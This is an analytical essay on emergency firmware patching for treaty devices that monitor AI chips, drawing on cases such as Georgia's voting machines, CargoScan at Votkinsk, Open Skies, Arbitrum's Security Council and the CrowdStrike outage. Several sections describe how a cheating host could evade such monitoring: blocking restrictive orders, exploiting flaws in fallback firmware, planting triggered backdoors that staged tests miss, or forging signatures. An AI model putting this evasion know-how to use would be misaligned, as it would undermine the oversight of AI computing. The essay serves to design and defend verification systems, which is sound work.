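In May 2023, Georgia announced that it would install the update after the 2024 election. The Georgia Secretary of State's office (2023) said staff would have to update and retest nearly 45,000 pieces of equipment, which would take tens of thousands of hours. No jurisdiction had yet used the new version in an election, so Georgia wanted to run pilots first. Officials also pointed out that a hand audit and a full recount had supported the 2020 result. In the meantime, they would check every county's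 equipment, including software hashes, to make sure nobody had changed the code.

Halderman replied that the announcement gave attackers nearly 18 months to prepare for a presidential election run on machines with known flaws. He also thought the hash checks would achieve little. At best they would confirm that a machine was running the flawed version, and malware could fake the result because the machine itself produced it. The same objection would apply to a treaty device if its attestation depended on the suspect firmware.

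Dominion had hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess the attacks, and MITRE called them "operationally infeasible". But MITRE had no access to the equipment and assumed that officials kept strict control of it. That assumption was already false, because in early 2021 insiders in at least one Georgia county had let outsiders use the election equipment, and the software spread widely. More than 25 security experts asked MITRE to withdraw its analysis.

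Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to change votes in past elections. The risk has since become somewhat less theoretical. Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* that in August 2026 a Princeton researcher used AI to scan public databases and exploited a known weakness in the state's system. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show that anyone has tampered with an election.

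Georgia did not install the update after the 2024 election either. As of April 2025, lawmakers hadn't funded it (Niesse, 2025). They later postponed until 2028 a separate plan to stop counting votes from QR codes, according to ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026).

On October 1, 2026, a divided vote of Georgia's State Election Board called for updating the software, and some members voted to invite federal agencies to help if the secretary of state didn't comply, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026). Early voting was due to start twelve days later. The state's case for waiting was reasonable in 2023, when a presidential election was approaching and the update was untried. It was much weaker by 2026, but twelve days was far too short to update 45,000 machines safely.

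Georgia could have installed the certified update without any other government's consent, so we can learn little about rival states from the case. Georgia's paper ballots also give officials a second record to audit, while a treaty device might produce the only record of a chip's work. Even with paper ballots, an audit can't help if a hacked machine has printed the wrong choices in both the code and the text.

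### An X-ray machine at a Soviet missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. About 30 American inspectors lived at the factory gate to check that no SS-20 left. The United States had built an X-ray system, CargoScan, to look inside the railcars carrying missiles out.

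CargoScan was a machine for monitoring the Soviet Union. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, and then its equipment and operating procedures, before scanning could begin, according to an official history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two governments signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures in December 1989, and the Americans declared the system ready in February 1990.

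Soviet officials disagreed, questioning how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the machine together and whether the X-rays were safe. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that they also worried about the missile's solid fuel and what the images might reveal of its design. The host of an AI data centre could raise a similar objection to a firmware change that gave a device access to more data.

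The official history from FAS describes what followed:

1. On March 1, a railcar with a missile came out of the factory. The Americans asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building at the gate, under constant American watch.
2. On March 9, Soviet officials said the railcar would leave without a scan. The American commander declared that this denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked to see inside the missile's canister, as the treaty allowed. The Soviets opened it.
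3. Two more railcars left that day after inspection by hand, also without a scan.
4. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do its job.
5. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning missiles.

The direct harm was small. According to Lifflander, the inspectors shone torches along the first missile and saw that it had three stages, like an SS-25, rather than two, like an SS-20. The political harm may have been greater, because American opponents of the treaty were already using CargoScan's delays to argue that nobody could verify it. The Soviets also told the Americans that the factory's fines for late delivery had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay them.

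The Votkinsk inspectors could hold a suspicious railcar in a building for nine days. A treaty body can't easily do the same with an AI chip, which may be computing the whole time. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, treat Votkinsk as one model for AI inspections but warn that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. The CargoScan dispute was over a single new machine, but under an AI treaty, the same kind of dispute could return with every major update.

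### One refusal under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, which had 34 members in 2018, lets them fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory but limits how much detail the sensors may capture. A new aircraft needs the consent of every participating state, the same rule as in the basic flexHEG configuration.

In 2018, Russia sought approval for its Tu-214ON aircraft, which carried a digital camera. According to TASS's *US refuses to certify Russian plane for Open Skies Treaty inspections*, 72 experts from 23 states inspected it near Moscow from September 2 to 11. Every delegation except the American one then signed the approval. The Russian official in charge of treaty matters said the head of the US delegation gave no reasons and cited direct instructions from Washington.

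The United States soon reversed its refusal. A senior State Department official told the Senate on September 18 that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States announced its consent the next day and gave it formally on September 24, thirteen days after refusing (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). Officials said that an extensive review had confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor met the treaty's requirements.

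There are good reasons to think the delay was mainly political. The participating states had already approved the same camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. The month before the refusal, President Trump signed a law that restricted spending on the certification until officials assured Congress that it wouldn't harm national security, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018). Critics in Congress argued that the treaty favoured Russia, which also restricted flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad. But officials never said what the additional experts had discussed, so a real technical question can't be ruled out.

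The refusal did little harm, because a wider dispute had already stopped all treaty flights that year. *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (Air Force Times, 2018) reports that the two governments had also barred each other's crews from staying overnight at certain bases. The chairman of the Senate committee said the United States could manage without the flights, but 32 other members lacked its alternative sources. States in country C's position would have the same problem if A and B let an AI verification system stall.

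Russia wanted to add a new capability, and no security flaw went unpatched while it waited, so the case is closer to a dispute over a routine firmware upgrade than to one over an emergency patch. It still shows that a single approver can reject, without explaining why, a change that 22 others accept.

### Which delays bought real scrutiny?

| Delay | Main cause | What the wait achieved | Known harm |
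|---|---|---|---|
| Compound, 9 to 10 days | Fixed waiting periods | Time to replace a flawed fix with a better one | About 200,000 COMP, some $60 million |
| Georgia, certification, 5 months | Federal testing | A check against a standard that the flawed version had also met | None known |
| Georgia, installation, over 42 months | Workload, elections and money | Little after the planned pilots | No known attack, but the flaws stayed open |
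| CargoScan, roughly a month | Dispute over procedures | Changes that met Soviet concerns without weakening the scan | At least three missiles left unscanned |
| Open Skies, 13 days | Probably US politics | An extra review with no published findings | Little, as no flights took place |

The five days of expert talks at Votkinsk achieved the most for the time they took. The experts had the disputed machine in front of them and a list of specific objections. But the governments sent them only after the missiles had left, so an earlier visit might have avoided the crisis.

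Compound's seven-day process is harder to judge. Public discussion exposed the problem with Proposal 63 before the proposal could do any damage, but the original bug had passed through the same process. Once people understood the problem, the remaining days mostly gave users time to claim more tokens.

### What an emergency rule would have changed

At Compound, a power to pause rewards could have prevented much of the loss. If the Pause Guardian had been able to use it within hours, the 202,472.5 COMP that arrived later would have been safe. But a pause that made every claim fail would have broken other services, just as Proposal 63 would have. The designers would have had to build a pause that let those services' transactions go through without paying a reward, and test it beforehand. Tally, which makes voting software for such systems, also raised the idea of a faster vote with a higher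 threshold. Compound's voters could have met a higher threshold easily, since both emergency proposals drew more than a million votes.

The treaty already contained a kind of emergency rule for Votkinsk. When the inspectors couldn't use the CargoScan scanner, they could ask to look inside the canister. This gave them evidence about the first missile without forcing the Soviets to accept the scanner. It worked because the negotiators had agreed on the substitute years before anyone needed it.

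Faster approval would have done little for Georgia. If the EAC had certified the update on the day it arrived, the state would have had it five months sooner but still left it uninstalled for years. Halderman suggests that the EAC should withdraw certification from a flawed version once a fix is available, much as a firmware lifetime makes an old version expire. That would put pressure on states to install fixes, but if the deadline fell just before an election, officials might have to choose between uncertified machines and a rushed update. States would need enough time and money to install the fix before the deadline.

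If the Open Skies Treaty had let 22 of 23 states approve an aircraft, the aircraft would have been approved on September 11, but this would not have led to any flights that year. The United States and Russia could still hold up flights in other ways, and a government that loses a vote on treaty firmware could similarly refuse to let anyone install the update in its data centres.

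## What can states authorise in advance?

The inspectors at Votkinsk could look inside a missile canister because negotiators had agreed on that substitute years earlier. The parties to an AI treaty could also decide before any emergency what a few approvers may do about a firmware flaw without waiting for the rest. The flexHEG papers describe some parts of an emergency procedure, such as expiring licences and a restricted mode, but not a full one. The procedures described here therefore combine those designs with rules that blockchain services and certification bodies already use.

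| Option | Who triggers it | What the device enforces | How it ends | Main abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive measure | A few approvers | One function stays off or works within narrower limits | On a fixed date | Stopping a rival's chips |
| Fallback image signed beforehand | A few approvers, or the expiry of the current firmware | Simpler firmware with fewer permitted uses | The approvers sign a new version | A host moves to the fallback to exploit a flaw in it |
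| Provisional patch | A majority of approvers | New code that stops working on a set date | Ratification or expiry | Hidden code does its damage before the date |
| Emergency body | A standing group | Any code the group signs | The group or the full membership replaces the code | The group oversteps its purpose |

### Switching something off

A restrictive measure is a signed order that sets one of the switches the approvers have already reviewed as part of the ordinary firmware, so it adds no code. In the opening case, a switch might make every device reject the type of message that causes the undercount. The order would name the switch, the devices it covers and the time it ends, so approvers could check it in minutes.

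Some switches would help a cheating host. If an order turned off the code that merges logs from different chips, the host could run a large training job and the devices would miss most of it. A treaty should allow only switches that limit what the AI chip can do, and none that limit what the device records.

The host controls the network, so delivering the order is harder than writing it. A host will pass on an order that stops a leak of its own secrets, but it can block one that stops it from cheating. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a remote off-switch is reliable only if devices need a licence that expires, so that they stop working when no new one arrives. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence state the lowest firmware version it covers. The licence could also list the switches that must be off.

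A host can then ignore an order only until its licence expires, which is up to three months with three-month licences. One-day licences cut this to a day, but a broken network link would also stop the chips within a day. To make frequent renewal easier, Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, devices that let licences into a data centre without letting data out by the same path.

Suppose a licence needs q signatures from n approvers. As with updates, any n − q + 1 approvers can block a licence by refusing to sign, so a group of that size can insist that every licence include a restriction. The same group could also refuse to sign any licences, which would stop every chip. Changing the threshold alone can't give a group the first power without the second. For example, if two of three approvers must sign each licence, any two can impose a restriction on the third or shut down every chip.

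#### Should it take fewer signatures than a patch?

There is a good argument for a lower approval threshold for orders to use an existing switch. Such an order can't hide a backdoor, so it needs little review, and the approvers can reverse it.

But a state could also use a shutdown as an attack. If an order stops 100,000 AI chips for four days, their owner loses 9.6 million chip-hours, worth $19.2 million at an illustrative $2 each. A developer in a close race might care more about losing the four days than the money. Aarne and Petrie discuss deliberately giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI computing, so that states that are behind could press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A badly written emergency rule could give states the same leverage without anyone having agreed to it.

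The lower threshold is therefore easier to justify for narrow switches than for a full stop. Three limits would make abuse less attractive:

- **Scope.** The order applies to every device with the affected firmware, including those of the states that sign it. This doesn't guarantee equal harm, because one state may own far more of these devices than another.
- **Duration.** The device ignores any order after, say, four days.
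- **Repeat use.** The device accepts an order for the same switch only once every 90 days. Without this rule, two approvers could renew a four-day order for ever. With it, they can keep the switch off for at most about 4% of the time.

The limit on repeat use should apply to each switch separately. If a single limit covered all switches, a state that knew of two flaws could reveal one, wait for the other states to use up their order on it, and then exploit the second.

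ENS DAO, a blockchain organisation that runs a naming system on Ethereum, has a security council whose only power is to cancel proposals that voters have passed. Cancelling a proposal takes four of the council's eight members. ENS DAO warns that an attacker who controlled the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council's power. To limit this risk, the system lets anyone permanently switch off the power to cancel from July 24, 2026, two years after the system started. A treaty could similarly make its emergency powers lapse after a few years unless every party renewed them.

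None of these limits stops approvers from refusing to sign licences. The only technical protection against that is a mode that lets chips keep working without a licence.

### A fallback image signed beforehand

A fallback image is a second, simpler version of the firmware that all the approvers review and sign before any emergency. The device stores it and switches to it if enough approvers order the switch, or if the current firmware or licence expires. The fallback image might let chips work only in small groups, or run only AI models that the approvers have already declared safe.

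The fallback should share as little code as possible with the main firmware. If both versions read network messages in the same way, the malformed message will work against both. The fallback also needs its own version counter, because it will usually be older than the main firmware and ordinary rollback protection would reject it.

Petrie and colleagues describe a permanent form of this idea, which they call a baseline ruleset and compare to a bill of rights. Chip owners could always carry out certain kinds of computation, whatever the approvers decided. A malicious shutdown would then do much less harm. But the guarantee also makes flaws in the baseline very hard to fix:

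1. Devices enforce updates through expiry. A host that refuses a new version eventually loses normal operation and drops to the baseline.
2. If the baseline could expire too, the approvers could stop every chip by refusing to renew it, and the guarantee would be worthless.
3. The baseline therefore never expires. A host that finds a useful flaw in it can let its ordinary firmware lapse and stay on the baseline for good.

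A limit on the size of chip groups would contain some of the damage, but the baseline's own code has to enforce that limit. According to Petrie and colleagues, the device would need to check how its group is connected and how much data can leave the group. If the flaw is in that check, a host could join thousands of chips while each device reported a small group. Permanently approving a model as safe is also risky, because people may discover its dangers long after its release.

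A fallback that expires after a year or two would be easier to repair, because a host could not keep a flawed version past its expiry date. But a refusal to renew the fallback could stop chips from working, and a shorter lifetime would give their owners less notice. Hosts will therefore want a longer lifetime than states that worry about cheating. Early versions would probably need a shorter lifetime, because their code is more likely to contain undiscovered flaws.

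### A patch that expires

Some flaws need new code, and states can agree in advance to let a majority of them install a provisional patch for a limited time. In the opening case, ordinary updates might need all three approvers, while any two could approve a patch that lasts 21 days.

The device has to enforce the limits itself, using code or hardware that the patch can't alter. It should refuse any provisional patch that would last longer than the limit allows, and block changes to the table of approvers, the update procedure and the clock. It should raise its minimum version number only after ratification. Otherwise, a patch that the approvers later reject would already have prevented the device from going back to any older version.

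A provisional patch's expiry can't undo harm already done, and malicious code could copy a model's weights or steal a signing key on its first day. The device should therefore keep its private key in separate hardware, where the firmware can use the key but not read it. Each report should also include the provisional firmware version that produced it, so the parties know which records to check again if the patch turns out to be bad.

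Bloc B may object that A and C can now put code on its chips. The treaty could let each host choose between installing the provisional patch and running the fallback image. B would then never have to run code that its experts distrusted, but its hosts couldn't keep running the flawed firmware either. Hosts that chose the fallback would lose computing capacity, so B would accept this arrangement only if the fallback allowed a reasonable amount of work.

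#### Checking the patching process first

The EU already lets makers of certified products install some urgent fixes before evaluators have finished checking them. Its certification scheme uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Under rules the European Commission (2024) adopted, a maker can have its patching procedure assessed along with the product. A laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as described, and that changes to the parts kept separate from the certified part can't affect its security.

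The maker can then install a patch under that procedure, but must act within five working days:

- If the patch lies outside the certified part of the product, the maker reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If it is a type of minor change agreed beforehand, the maker sends it to the laboratory for review.
- If it fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects, the maker sends it for re-evaluation but may install it at the same time.

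A major change that fixes a newly found but non-critical flaw has to go through the scheme's ordinary review, so makers in a hurry have a reason to call a flaw critical. Under a treaty, somebody other than the patch's author should decide whether a flaw is critical.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives fixing an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change, which calls for re-evaluation. It also states that several minor changes can together amount to a major one. Treaty approvers could use the same principle against a state that spreads a hidden flaw over several harmless-looking patches.

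A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 9569, sets out how to assess patch management under the Common Criteria. Its requirements cover only the initial product and the maker's processes, not tests of the final patched product (ISO, 2023). Such an assessment can show that a maker produces patches carefully, but not that a particular patch is harmless, because A could follow an approved process perfectly and still add a backdoor.

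FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for government use, faces the same choice with cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and sign data. An accredited laboratory must normally validate these modules, and a security fix can make the validated version out of date. FedRAMP's 2025 policy lets providers use patched versions before validation is complete, so they don't have to keep running a module with a known flaw. Like the EU rules, this policy works best when the maker wants its product to be secure.

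### An emergency body that can install code

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and holders of its token vote on changes to its software. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, an ordinary software change typically takes at least 42 days. But in a true security emergency, nine of the twelve elected members of Arbitrum's Security Council can install any code immediately. They must later publish a report explaining what they did and why.

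The council also needs nine signatures for routine upgrades, which then go through waiting periods of at least about 18 days. An earlier version of the rules required only seven signatures for routine changes, and ChainSecurity's *Arbitrum Security Council AIP* covers the proposal to raise the number to nine. Arbitrum's emergency upgrades are therefore faster because they skip the waiting periods, while the number of signatures stays the same.

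With a threshold of nine out of twelve, four members can block a decision. Arbitrum's rules recommend that no organisation have more than three members, so that none can control the council or veto its decisions. Two rival blocs would probably not accept such a limit. If each chose six members who voted together, either side could block any decision. A standing council would make B's experts available at short notice, but B would keep its veto.

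#### Three uses of the power

In September 2024, the Arbitrum Security Council dealt with two flaws, one of which could have crashed every computer on the network. Members heard of the problem on September 18 and received the source code and an outside audit on the 21st. They had enough signatures by the evening of the 22nd but waited until the 25th so that operators could prepare (Arbitrum Security Council, *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*, 2024).

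The public received the compiled software before the source code, which gave attackers less to work with. The council also had an order ready to pause all programs of the affected type if someone discovered the flaw early. It never needed the order, but having it ready made the three-day wait much safer.

The second case is more troubling as a precedent. In April 2026, the council froze about 30,766 units of Ether, worth $71 million, linked to a theft from a service called Kelp DAO (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026). The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly replaced a core piece of code with a version that could send transactions in another user's name, used it to move the money to a frozen address, and then restored the original code. Only a further Arbitrum governance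 decision can release the funds.

Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum supported the rescue, but several wanted published rules on when the council may use this power. The rescue was meant only to freeze something, but its temporary code could impersonate any user. A treaty should classify an emergency step by the code it installs, whatever its stated purpose.

In May 2026, the Arbitrum Security Council responded to a flaw in the approval system itself. Anyone could have made the bridge between Arbitrum and Ethereum give up its right to deliver voter-approved upgrades. According to the council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), members blocked the one harmful instruction and left the full repair for a later upgrade. About 66 hours passed between the first notice and the block, but signing and executing the finished transaction took only 40 minutes. The change was a single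 check, so the council decided an outside audit was unnecessary.

An attack would also have had to wait seven days in a queue, during which the council could have stopped it. Treaty devices have no such queue, and a malformed message takes effect at once. All three accounts come from the council, whose members share an interest in keeping the network running. The accounts show that a prepared group can review and sign code within days, but give little evidence of whether rival governments could.

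### When the signature check fails

Every option so far depends on the device being able to distinguish a real signature from a forged one. If it can't, an attacker can also forge an emergency order or patch.

A stolen key is the easiest failure to prepare for. If two approvers must sign each patch, one stolen key isn't enough to authorise it, and each approver can keep a spare key. The factory stores a hash of the spare public key in the device, and the approver locks away the matching private key. If someone steals the main key, the approver reveals the spare public key, and the device accepts it only if it matches the stored hash.

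A mathematical weakness in the signature scheme is far worse, because it can simultaneously expose every approver that uses it. An attacker could forge signatures from A, B and C, and the device could not distinguish their real patch from a fake.

#### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, researchers announced that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a weakness of this kind in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher who guided the model wasn't an expert in this type of cryptography.

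HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, and used it to speed up the search for the private key. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its intended security.

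Doubling the size of its keys would have removed much of HAWK's advantage over other schemes. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026). No deployed product used HAWK, so no one had to replace keys in an emergency.

A treaty device might rely on a signature scheme that later proves weak. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for flexHEG updates, and many of those schemes are fairly new. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that public-key cryptography rests on only a handful of hard problems, and that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. He adds that the HAWK attack combined known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

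#### A second, independent algorithm

The parties can prepare for a signature algorithm being broken by having every approver sign each update with two different algorithms. The device must require both signatures, as the Caliptra chip design does. An attacker who breaks one algorithm still can't forge an approval, and the parties have time to replace the broken one. If the device accepted either signature alone, an attacker could forge an approval by breaking either algorithm.

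The two algorithms should depend on different mathematical problems. The attack on HAWK doesn't work against Falcon, a related scheme that rests on a different problem, but both use lattices. A more cautious choice would pair a lattice scheme with one built only from hash functions. The device already relies on a hash to identify the firmware, so this adds few new assumptions. But if both algorithms sign the same hash, and an attacker can create a harmless file and a malicious one that share it, both signatures on the harmless file will also be valid for the malicious one. Using a different hash function for each signature would reduce that risk.

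Spare keys don't help much if they use the broken algorithm, because an attacker can start calculating a spare's private key once the approver reveals its public key. A demonstration attack on the weakened HAWK challenge took only a few hours. At least one spare should therefore use an algorithm that the device doesn't normally rely on.

Using two algorithms also can't fix a mistake in the code that counts signatures. The device could run two separately written checks and require both to pass. But if an attacker can get past both checks, and the checks are in read-only memory, the parties would have to replace the hardware and use other monitoring until it is replaced.

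### The opening case, hour by hour

Suppose the treaty has three approvers, A, B and C. Permanent updates need all three signatures, while licences, restrictive orders and provisional patches need two. Licences last 24 hours, restrictive orders four days and provisional patches 21 days. These figures and the times below are illustrative.

| Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The researcher sends the malformed message to all three approvers at once. |
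| Hour 3 | Engineers from B and C reproduce the undercount on test devices. |
| Hour 6 | A and C order devices to reject this type of message. From now on, they sign only licences that include the order. |
| Hour 30 | The last licence without the order expires. Devices that haven't accepted the order switch to the fallback image. |
| Hour 48 | A submits its fix with the source code and build tools. |
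| Hour 72 | B and C have rebuilt and tested the fix. A and C sign it as a provisional patch, while B asks for more time. New licences require either the patch or the fallback. |
| Hour 96 | The last licence for the old firmware expires. |
| Hour 102 | The restrictive order ends. |
| Day 17 | B finishes its review and signs. The patch becomes permanent, and devices raise their minimum version number. |
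| Day 24 | The provisional patch would have expired on this day without B's signature. |

The order has to stay in force until the last licence for the old firmware expires. A three-day order would have ended at hour 78, and hosts could then have exploited the flaw for another 18 hours.

Assuming a 5% daily risk, as before, the chance that someone first exploits the flaw before hour 30 is about 6%. Without emergency powers, the devices would stay exposed for two days while A wrote the fix, and then until all three approvers had signed. If each review took 10 days on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of a first exploit during that time would be about 59%. Neither figure includes cheating that began before the report.

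The plan depends on having a switch that happens to fit the flaw. If chips need this type of message to work together, rejecting it would break up every large group, and the approvers would have to use the fallback image at hour 6. The plan also depends on C being willing to act against B's wishes. If there were only two blocs and the licence needed both signatures, either bloc could restrict the devices by itself, but it could also stop every chip by itself. Installing new code would require both blocs to agree.

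### False emergencies

A state might falsely report a flaw to stop its rivals' chips or to rush through a patch. The parties should therefore require a demonstration of the flaw that another approver can reproduce on a test device, which takes hours for the malformed message.

Some claims are much harder to check than others. The HAWK attack came with code that anyone could run. In the same project, Claude improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. That attack is far too slow to carry out, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. If a state claims to have found a weakness in the signature scheme but has no working demonstration, the approvers may have to decide on a restriction before they know whether the claim is true. A narrow, short-term restriction is then easier to defend than new code.

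A demonstration also can't show whether a state has saved up a real flaw for a convenient moment. The other states still have to fix the flaw, but they can make this tactic less useful by not letting the state that reported it write the only patch, and by reviewing the code of every emergency patch again afterwards.

### What if ratification fails?

Suppose B still hasn't signed on day 24. The treaty has to specify in advance what the devices do next, because every option favours some party.

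If they return to the old firmware, the flaw returns too, so a state whose hosts were exploiting it could bring it back by doing nothing. If they keep the patch, two signatures are enough to install permanent code, so A and C can avoid B's veto by declaring an emergency.

Switching to the fallback image avoids both problems, but every host loses computing capacity, and B gains the same bargaining power it would have whenever firmware is about to expire. The fallback still seems the best default of the three, if it is secure and allows enough ordinary work to make the loss bearable.

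The parties could add one short extension, perhaps ten days, if B identifies a specific fault that the others can reproduce. B should also be able to submit its own fix. A and C would then have to review B's code, and might want more time too.

If B proves that A's patch contains a hidden change, moving to the fallback is not enough, because every report from a patched device since hour 72 becomes suspect. The parties may also need to replace any keys the patch could have accessed.

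## How should a fix reach the devices?

Once enough approvers have signed A's fix, hosts have to install it on every affected device. Installing it everywhere at once closes the flaw soonest, but a faulty fix could then stop every AI chip in both blocs at about the same time. A staged rollout limits that damage. Hosts install the fix on a small group of devices first, engineers check that those devices still work, and a stop rule agreed beforehand determines whether a larger group comes next.

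Software and chip companies have plenty of experience with staged rollouts, but their customers usually want the update. Under an AI treaty, some hosts may prefer to leave the flaw unfixed. The only evidence on installing updates between rivals comes from published designs and inferences from them.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update for Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on customers' computers. Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.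 Many also needed repair by hand, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025) reports, and it took until July 29 to get about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of update that had 21 fields, when Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Tests and four earlier updates had used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On July 19, an update put a specific condition in that field. CrowdStrike's checking tool passed the update because the tool treated Falcon as supplying 21 values. Falcon then read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

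CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update skipped all this because it contained configuration data, which the company didn't treat as code. CrowdStrike had been releasing 10 to 12 such updates a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget. Sending the update to a few dozen machines first would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes.

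Treaty approvers could make the same mistake with a restrictive measure, which also changes a setting without adding code. The existing code that the setting activates may have a fault that appears only when it runs. Approvers should therefore test every such setting on real devices before an emergency. Even an urgent order could go to a few hundred devices first and to the rest an hour later.

CrowdStrike now sends these updates to successively wider groups and waits to collect data after each step. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that Falcon can now also detect when a machine keeps crashing and switch it to a safe mode, and that customers can lock their systems to a particular version of the content. A treaty could copy the safe mode but couldn't let hosts lock the version, because a host could then keep the flawed version.

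### What can a first group show?

Suppose A's fix has a fault that disables 1 device in 500, at random. Each device then has a 0.998 chance of surviving, and all 1,000 devices in a first group survive with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Raising it to 95% takes about 1,500 devices, and 99% takes about 2,300. Rarer faults need much larger groups.

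| Devices that fail | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If none of the 1,000 devices fails, the approvers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. In a fleet of 100,000, nearly 300 devices could still fail.

Some devices also fail for unrelated reasons. If 1 in 2,000 would break down during the test anyway, a rule that stops the rollout at the first failure in a group of 1,000 would halt a good fix 39% of the time. Stopping at the third failure cuts false alarms to about 1%, but catches the 1-in-500 fault only 46% of the time. Testing 5,000 devices and stopping at the seventh failure keeps false alarms at about 1% and catches the fault 97% of the time.

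These figures assume that the first group resembles the whole fleet. If the fault affects only one chip model and no device in the group has that chip, the test will miss it however large the group is. The health checks also have to cover rare events, so engineers should restart some of the devices, renew their licences and make them exchange logs with unpatched ones. They should also compare the signed totals with those from the old firmware on the same job, since a device can keep running while it miscounts.

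Unlike CrowdStrike, a treaty body can't always trust the crash reports it receives. If B wants to delay the fix, its hosts can trigger the stop rule by unplugging seven of their own devices. The first group should therefore include devices from A, B and C, and a stop should expire after perhaps a day unless someone else can reproduce the fault.

#### Why a hidden function gets through

The 86% figure holds only if each device is as likely to fail during the test as it is later. Someone who plants a hidden function can make the chance of failure during the test practically zero. Suppose one particular 16-byte value triggers the function. If 1,000 devices each read a million random 16-byte messages a second for a week, the chance that any of them reads that value is about 2 in 10²⁴. A trigger set for a date next year is simpler, and the test is just as unlikely to set it off.

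Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for a factory inspection, where it works better. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors test one finished device in every thousand in detail, the inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device. They can image its chip and compare it with the design, so they may see the change without triggering it. With a malicious patch, every device runs the same file, so anything reviewers could learn by adding devices to the first group, they could learn sooner by reading the code more closely.

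A staged rollout limits how many devices run the patch while experts are still reading its code. That helps if the patch contains a hidden function meant to act at once, such as copying a model's weights on the first day.

### Which side installs first?

The first group of devices to get the fix bears the risk that it fails, and the last group stays exploitable longest. When a flaw leaks secrets, a host has to weigh these risks against each other. With the malformed-message flaw, a host that wants to cheat would prefer to go last, because other hosts would test the fix while its own devices stayed exploitable.

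Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could quietly delay installing the fix until the others had finished. It would then be the only state still able to break the new rules. Rollback protection makes this worse for the others because it stops them from returning to the old version.

| Order | If the fix is faulty | Largest gap between the blocs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Both blocs lose most of their AI chips | None, if everyone installs on time | No warning before the damage |
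| Reciprocal steps | Losses stay within the steps taken so far | One step | Whoever moves last can stop before finishing |
| Randomly chosen groups | Losses stay within the groups drawn so far | Small in large groups, but varies by chance | Needs a full list of devices and a fair draw |

In a reciprocal rollout, state A updates a tenth of its devices and state B does the same once it has seen A's attestations, so neither is ever more than a tenth ahead. But if A has 100,000 devices and B has 40,000, A's last tenth is 10,000 devices, enough for a large training run, while B's is 4,000. Towards the end, the parties could count devices instead of percentages. They could also alternate which state goes first from one patch to the next.

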